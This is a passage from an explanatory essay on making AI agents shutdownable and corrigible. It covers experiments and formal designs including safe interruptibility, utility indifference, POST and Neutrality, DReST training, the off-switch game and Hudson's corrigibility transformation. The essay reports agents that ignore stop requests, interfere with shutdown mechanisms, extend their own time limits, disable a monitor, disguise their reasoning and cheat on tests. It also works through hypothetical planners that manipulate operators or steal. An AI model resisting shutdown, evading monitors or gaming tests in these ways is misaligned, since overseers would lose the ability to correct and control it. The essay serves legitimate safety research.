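The budget warning was an instruction to stop immediately, but some agents treated it as a reason to finish faster. Kimi K3, for example, responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the tests without a signature check, agents failed to comply with this warning more often than with any other request, at rates of 20.6% on SWE-bench and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench. An operator who wants an agent to stop should probably not mention a shortage of time or tokens.

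On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, and more of the late responses claimed that the task was nearly finished. This pattern could come from a planner that values only its final plan, since it would gain most from delaying a stop just before an improvement, or from a model that had merely learned the human habit of finishing a job.

The agents' stated reasons aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. A separate model categorized the responses by their text, which may not reflect what caused the behavior. On SWE-bench, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

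An earlier experiment led to a similar dispute. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied to an early version of these results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, without being told which took priority.

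When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear in the instructions that shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. The results were the same when the instructions added that a newer model would replace the one being shut down. All three models also complied every time if the shutdown request came after the task was finished. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim their wording would work everywhere, and other clarified instructions they tried worked less well.

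A commenter objected that the models might have recognized that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but given more weight to the explicit instruction. If so, developers can't rely on writing an instruction for every such conflict. One of the investigators replied that the results don't require a general tendency toward self-preservation, only a model that follows instructions and notices that a shutdown would interrupt its task. In both explanations, the problem comes from the unfinished task, as it did for the job planner. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task with no significant harm at stake, so it is weak evidence about how models would behave in a catastrophe.

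In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them, sometimes modified "its own execution script", including to extend a time limit. The released code, however, suggests that the system edited the experiment file it was supposed to edit, not the program that ran and supervised the experiments. The released prompts contain no instruction to leave the time limit alone.

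### Recorded tasks and live ones

ShutdownMod tests only how an agent responds to a request. The experimenters blocked any commands the agent proposed, and an agent that chose to stop didn't have to end a running process. So the results can't show whether an agent would leave a live system in a safe state, or whether work it had already started would continue after it stopped.

The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.975 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, they averaged 0.430 before the shutdown exchange and 0.788 after it. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection averaged 0.807, so the SWE-chat tests didn't stand out by this measure. However, these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognized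 the tests.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on working websites where their actions had lasting effects. The interruptions changed the request instead of ending the task. A message added, corrected or withdrew a requirement when the agent was 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. The new information never invalidated earlier progress, so these tests don't measure how well an agent can undo what it has done.

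Corrections can also fail while a model is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 60% when new information arrived late, often because the model treated the correction as unreliable and continued with the original problem. They added a sentence to the reasoning trace, in the model's own voice, stating that the user had provided the update. This fixed the failure on the easier mathematics problems but not on AIME or the programming tasks.

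ShutdownMod also can't detect an agent that would manipulate its operator into never requesting shutdown. Every test begins with a request, so such an agent could score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when the request arrives, which would test for the behavior that Thornley's First Theorem predicts.

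## Designs meant to make a planner indifferent to being halted

The job planner scored higher on average when it sent its operator a distracting message (62.7) than when it didn't interfere with the halt (58.5). Its best plan would improve from 52 to 65 if it wasn't halted first. Sending the message subtracted 1 from its score but reduced the chance of a halt before that improvement from 1/2 to 1/10. A designer could forbid the message, but the planner might then find another way to delay the halt. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the planner models, how it learns or how it scores outcomes, so that it gains nothing from a delay.

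### Leaving the halt out of the model

Ordinary branch-and-bound has no incentive to delay a halt, because its model contains jobs, hours and values but no operator. It scores every plan as if the search will run to the end. Even if a designer added the message as an action that lowers a plan's value by 1, the planner would score sending it at 64 and not sending it at 65.

A planner that ignores halts also fails to prepare for them. Suppose one search order gives a plan worth 52 now and 60 after the next step, while another gives nothing now and a plan worth 65 after the next step. The planner prefers the second order because it compares only the final values, 65 and 60. But if there is an even chance of a halt before the next step finishes, the first order averages 56 and the second 32.5. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes the same problem in agents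 that act as if they will never be shut down. They make long-term investments even when they will probably be shut down before the investments pay off, and they have no reason to keep their shutdown mechanism working.

The designer can fix the first of these problems by giving the planner a schedule of halting probabilities that none of its actions can change. If the chance of a halt is fixed at 1/2, leaving the halt alone scores 58.5 and sending the message scores 57.5. Such a fixed schedule is the standard assumption for anytime algorithms, and the designer writes it into the planner's model whether or not it is true.

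It is harder to stop halts from influencing a planner that learns from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to go out, switch off the robot and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its program doesn't mention people or switches, but the interruptions lower the rewards in its data. Deleting the interrupted trips would bias the data, because only trips on dry days would remain.

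A designer could instead try to teach the planner that it cannot be halted. Thornley points out that this belief might be hard to instill, that the planner could discover it is false, and that it could distort the planner's other beliefs. For instance, a planner certain that nothing can shut it down might have to change its beliefs about physics to stay consistent.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make an interruption look like the agent's own choice. When it rains, a signal switches the robot to a different policy, under which it drives itself indoors. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

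- a function I(h), between 0 and 1, that determines whether to interrupt the agent after history h, for example because someone has pressed a button;
- an interruption policy π_INT, such as "drive indoors" or "stop moving";
- a number θ, also between 0 and 1, that limits how reliably the interruption takes effect.

If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action a after history h with probability

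θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h).

The number θ starts below 1 because an agent that people always interrupt at the edge of a cliff would never learn what happens there. It rises toward 1 over time.

A learning method is safely interruptible, in the asymptotic sense, if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. From the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, the value of following its own policy without further interruption must approach the value of the best policy for the uninterrupted task. For every I and every interruption policy, this must hold for some sequence of θ that approaches 1.

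Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show how an agent can fail this test. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, action a again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier.

| Policy | Value without interruptions | Value if interruptions in state 2 succeed at least half the time |
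|---|---|---|
| Always choose a | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 | At most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| Always choose b | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.8 |

The 0.25 in the 1.75 comes from the second reward, which is weighted by half and received at most half the time. The 0.5 is the most that all later rewards can add. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore always chooses b, so it never enters the state where people can interrupt it, and it stays 0.2 below the best uninterrupted policy.

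Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods that differ on exactly this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After earning reward r and arriving in state s′, they move the estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′;
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

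Here γ is the discount, 0.5 in the example. When an interruption forces action b in state 2, Sarsa counts the lost reward against entering state 2. Q-learning doesn't, because it uses the value of the best action there, regardless of which action the agent was forced to take. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the forced action.

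A job planner that learned from past searches would show the same difference, if a halt worked by making the planner itself return its current plan. A Sarsa planner would learn the averages, 58.5 for leaving the halt alone and 62.7 for the message. A Q-learning planner would learn 65 and 64. (This application is an inference from the update rules.)

The guarantee applies only in the long run and requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state forever. Every state must also be reachable from every other, so the proof doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. One schedule that works lets an interruption fail with probability 1/√n after n visits to a state. The failure rate is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000, which is high for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealized agent that learns any deterministic, computable environment, but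 no real computer could run that agent.

They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly instead of estimating values, can easily have the property. Developers often train language models with such methods. Scheduled halts are another open problem. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but a safely interruptible agent learns to act as if no halt will come. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the approach also requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, which may be hard to maintain for an agent that knows it exists.

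### Utility indifference

A different approach lets the planner model the halt but adds back any score it loses to the halt. Armstrong proposed this compensation, and Soares and colleagues used it to make agents indifferent to a future change in their utility functions. If the job planner receives 13 whenever the operator halts it early, its score is 52 + 13 = 65 with an early halt and 65 without one. Leaving the halt alone is then worth 65, and sending the message 64.

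The payment has to be about right. If it were 10, leaving the halt alone would be worth 63.5 and sending the message 63.7, so the planner would send it. If it were 16 and the planner could spend 1 to raise the chance of a halt to 9/10, it would do so. Branch-and-bound can't supply the exact figure before it finds the plan worth 65. It could use its optimality gap, which is never too small, but a loose upper bound would make the payment large enough to give the planner a reason to seek a halt. With an upper bound of 72, for instance, the payment would be 20.

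Full compensation also makes the planner careless about what happens after a halt. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of utility to maintain the routine that saves its plan when someone halts it. Without that routine, a halt yields nothing, but the compensation rises from 13 to 65 to cover the loss. The planner scores 65 if it lets the routine fail and 64 if it maintains it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists this among the known failures of utility indifference. The agent needn't preserve equipment that it uses only during shutdown, make sure that it receives the right instruction, or avoid building subagents that resist correction.

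A later version, causal indifference, scores each action as if something outside the agent's control had set the instruction. With the chance of a halt fixed at 1/2, maintaining the routine is worth 57.5 and neglecting it 32.5, so the planner maintains it. According to Carey and Everitt, this version also gives the agent a reason to avoid building subagents that won't shut down. It still gives the agent no reason to inform people properly. If the planner detects that its job list is out of date, telling the operator might lead to a useful halt, but the planner scores its actions as if they can't affect the halt.

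Now suppose another plan is worth 2 more because it takes over the processor that handles the operator's halt signal. Under utility indifference it scores 67, which beats 65, so the planner chooses it and the halt stops working. The planner would have chosen the same plan if the signal had gone through another machine, because indifference removes the reward for disabling a halt but adds no penalty. A designer could require every plan to leave the halt working and let branch-and-bound discard those that don't, as with a limit on stopping costs. But this requires a model that includes the halt and everything that could disable it, so a planner that leaves halting out of its model can't use it.

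Carey and Everitt give three conditions that together are enough to protect the human:

- Obedience: the agent, including any subagents, shuts down whenever the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available to them, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human below an acceptable level, which they set at zero.

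The proof starts with the cases where continuing would be worse than stopping. In these, a vigilant human asks for a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, which has a value of zero or more if the agent is cautious. Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

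Indifference to being halted doesn't secure any of these conditions by itself, so by this standard it is enough only if other safeguards do, such as a switch that works whatever the planner does, an operator who understands what the planner is doing, and a fallback plan.

### Preferences only between plans of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

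For the job planner, this means comparing actions one halting time at a time.

| When the operator halts the search | Leave the halt alone | Send the message |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next step | 52 | 51 |
| After the next step | 65 | 64 |

Leaving the halt alone is better in both rows. The message had the higher average only because it shifted probability from the first row to the second, and a planner that is indifferent between the rows gains nothing from that shift.

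For most agents, a lack of preference between plans of different lengths is unstable. If an ordinary agent is indifferent between a plan worth 52 now and one worth 65 later, raising the 65 to 66 makes it prefer the later plan. Thornley's Second Theorem relies on this sensitivity. A POST agent still has no preference between plans of different lengths however much either one improves, so its preferences are incomplete and the theorem doesn't apply.

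Thornley argues that such an agent wouldn't simply choose at random between allowing and resisting a halt, because real choices are rarely between one definite length and another. The halt could come early or late whether or not the planner sends the message, so both actions give some probability to both lengths. To settle such choices, Thornley adds a condition that competent agents should meet. An agent with no preference among lengths shouldn't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, if a shop gave you a free ice cream and spun a wheel to decide the flavor, you wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel if you had no preference among the flavors.

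Together with POST, extended to gambles, this gives a condition called Neutrality. Suppose options X and Y give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths. If X is at least as good as Y given each length, and better given at least one, the agent always chooses X. Thornley concludes that the agent never resists shutdown when resisting is worse in this sense than not resisting. This should almost always be the case, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals.

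Neutrality resembles the guarantee of an anytime algorithm, though the comparison isn't Thornley's. Branch-and-bound's error bound holds whenever the search stops, and Neutrality compares options at every halting time, regardless of how likely each time is. But the error bound follows from the algorithm, whereas Neutrality holds only if training has produced the right preferences.

Neutrality doesn't rank every pair of options. An agent might have to choose between adding $1 to its user's account now and adding $3 a step later, if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent shuts down early, and the second is better if it doesn't. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up an option's utility over all possible run lengths without weighting them by their actual probabilities. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 =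 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. Under the same rule, leaving the halt alone scores 52 + 65 = 117 for the job planner, and the message scores 115.

Such an agent behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it is halted. Hudson objects that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as guaranteed. Thornley's version lets designers reduce the weight of unlikely lengths by rescaling utilities during training, but the weights then have to suit the situations the agent meets later.

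The plan that disables the halt by accident and is worth 2 more also passes this test, with 54 against 52 and 67 against 65. Thornley describes an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its own shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. The proposed remedy is several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block all of them by chance.

Ignoring the probability of shutdown can also make an agent reckless. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. The chance that it is shut down before then is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals. Honest work would earn the user $100 on average and theft $3, but the agent steals because theft earns $1 more for any given shutdown time. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people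 shut it down and retrain it not to steal, which is a fair reply where the damage is reversible.

Neutrality can also fail to prevent resistance in two more technical cases. In the first, an agent takes its own survival as evidence that it is powerful. If it expects to make ten paperclips after resisting and surviving, but only two after being left to continue, Neutrality no longer rules out resistance. Thornley argues that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a feeble attempt. In the second, an agent arranges in advance to resist shutdown only if it gets good news. In an example adapted from Soares and colleagues, it can build a robot that will keep it running only if a coin toss makes continuing lucrative. Runs that end early are worth 2 with or without the robot, but the robot raises the average value of runs that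 end late from 2.5 to 3.3 by adding more lucrative ones. Under Neutrality, the agent therefore prefers to build the robot if it gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley expects that such commitments would require the agent to give something up, and without one the agent would still accept shutdown after the coin lands.

### Training experiments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this purpose, called DReST. The agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins. In the grid is a button that delays shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

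λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number below 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one. The other factor penalizes repetition. If λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen two short runs, a third short run has a factor of 0.9, while a long one has a factor of 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate, and the best policy is to choose between the lengths at random.

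The first experiments used very simple agents and a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. The agents collected about three-quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. This was 11% or 18% more than agents with an ordinary reward collected, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choice reduces overfitting. The agents' choice of length scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 means an even split.

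A later version on LessWrong, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, adds two language models with about eight billion parameters each. The experimenters trained them on 2,048 prompts that offered a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. They then tested the models on a kind of choice absent from the training, which was whether to accept a lower score at each run length for a higher chance that shutdown would come later. Accepting always raised the expected score, so the models faced the same trade-off as the job planner.

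| | Qwen3-8B, before | After | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying for a later shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The models learned the trained behavior almost perfectly and partly applied it to the new choice. After training, they favored not paying on nearly every prompt, but a Qwen model that samples its answers would still pay about 30% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so was better at every length, so it had partly learned a cruder rule than Neutrality. In an earlier test, the training reduced how often a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%. All these tests used short written scenarios, and the experimenters plan to try more realistic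 tasks.

In the comments on the post, one of the researchers conceded that POST doesn't stop an agent from creating subagents if doing so helps at every trajectory length. Exact copies would share the agent's neutrality. The agent wouldn't give up anything to hide its attempts to create other kinds of subagents, so people would probably notice those attempts.

### Uncertainty about the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a different approach in 2017 with the off-switch game. Their agent tries to maximize the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. It can go ahead, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Because the agent is uncertain, an instruction to stop gives it useful information about what the human wants.

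Suppose the job planner assigns probability 0.9 to continuing being worth 13 more to the operator than stopping, and probability 0.1 to a mistake in the job list that would make continuing worth 100 less. Always continuing is then worth 0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 100 = 1.7 on average. If the operator knows whether the list is right and stops the planner only when it is wrong, the average rises to 0.9 × 13 = 11.7. A planner whose goal is to benefit the operator would therefore give up some of that benefit to keep the stop button working.

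The result depends on how good the operator's judgment is and how uncertain the planner is. If the operator gives the wrong instruction a fraction e of the time, letting the operator decide is worth 11.7(1 − e) − 10e, which is better than going ahead if e is below about 46%. If the planner estimates only a 1% chance that going ahead is a mistake, that threshold falls to about 7%. An unjustifiably confident planner may therefore ignore people who could correct it.

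Carey and Everitt report that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the agent has an incentive to follow a human who gives optimal instructions, and that this approach meets all of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in some toy problems. They also report later work which found that the agent may ignore a less rational human, or ignore instructions because its initial beliefs were wrong. Hudson adds that the agent must already be trying to maximize the human's utility, which is a difficult open problem. An ordinary branch-and-bound planner doesn't meet this condition, because it treats the objective it receives as exactly right.

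### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method starts from almost any goal and constructs a version of it that accepts updates, including shutdown. It works in three steps:

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse an update at no cost. Costly ways of preventing updates, such as the message, are then pointless.
2. Reward each action with its predicted value under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses updates, even if it actually accepts them. The agent cares only about this immediate reward and receives it before the action takes effect.
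3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

The table applies these steps to the job planner, with a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the halt alone, refuse it if it comes | 65 | 65 |
| Leave the halt alone, accept it if it comes | 58.5 | 65.1 |
| Send the message, refuse any halt | 64 | 64 |
| Send the message, accept any halt | 62.7 | 64.1 |

The planner would refuse the halt under its original goal, but under the transformed goal it accepts the halt without interfering. As with utility indifference, the relevant values are 65 and 65 − 1, but here the planner receives them as predictions when it acts and gets no separate reward after a halt.

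Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels, and that the agent performs as well as it would under the original goal until someone requests an update. No other goal that leads the agent to accept updates does better when judged by the original goal. The agent also has no incentive to block an order that interrupts an action partway through.

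The theorems assume that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Preventing updates must also reduce the agent's expected reward at least slightly, since nothing discourages methods that don't. An extension covers subagents by penalizing the creation of any that resist updates, but it assumes the designer can identify the actions that create them. In practice, a neural network has to estimate the value of refusing updates, so the quality of the reward depends on those estimates.

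Hudson also tested the idea on language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. Three models received programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the goal was to pass the tests and the models knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate was 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat on 92% of the tasks, so accepting shutdown didn't make them behave any better while they were running.

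The plan that disables the halt by accident still scores higher under this design, 67.1 to 65.1. Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent shutdown as a side effect and that serious damage may occur before anyone can request an update.

### What indifference costs

Thorstad argues that some of these designs impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, using the POST agents as the example. Suppose a grid has two coins, only one of which an agent can reach in the two steps it is allowed, and pressing a button adds three more steps. An agent that maximizes coins presses the button and collects both. A neutral agent does so only half the time and otherwise collects only one. Adding more coins that can be reached only in the longer run can make the loss arbitrarily large.

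Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off with the money, so you shouldn't pay. This argument fails because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather lose $10 than your windshield. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run, so it isn't reasoning badly by its own standards. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent still loses the coins.

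Thornley's theory does limit the loss outside such grids, because an agent that is never certain of its halting time doesn't choose run lengths at random and can still make investments that benefit it later. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, which would count all the coins. Scoring well on the ordinary measure in these grids would require a preference for longer runs, which they want to avoid because it could lead the agent to resist being halted. They report that DReST adds little to the cost of training, but this doesn't address Thorstad's point about what the trained agent gives up.

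The job planner gives up an average of 4.2 points by not interfering with the halt, but this is measured by its own score, which may leave out the operator's reason for halting it. The agent that steals $2 and forfeits $100 does worse by the user's own standard, without making anyone safer. Thorstad's charge is strongest against losses like this one. Hudson's design avoids them in theory because, before any update, the agent chooses the same actions it would under its original goal, except those aimed at preventing updates.

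Thorstad says that whether these designs are worth their drawbacks depends on how often agents would otherwise resist being halted, and why. The best models in ShutdownMod almost always complied without any of these designs, though those tests couldn't detect an agent that prevents the request from being made.

On a single planning problem, a planner that accepts a halt loses at most the optimality gap. The loss has no such limit for an agent that would go on to other tasks, as in Thorstad's grid, where a longer run can always contain more coins.
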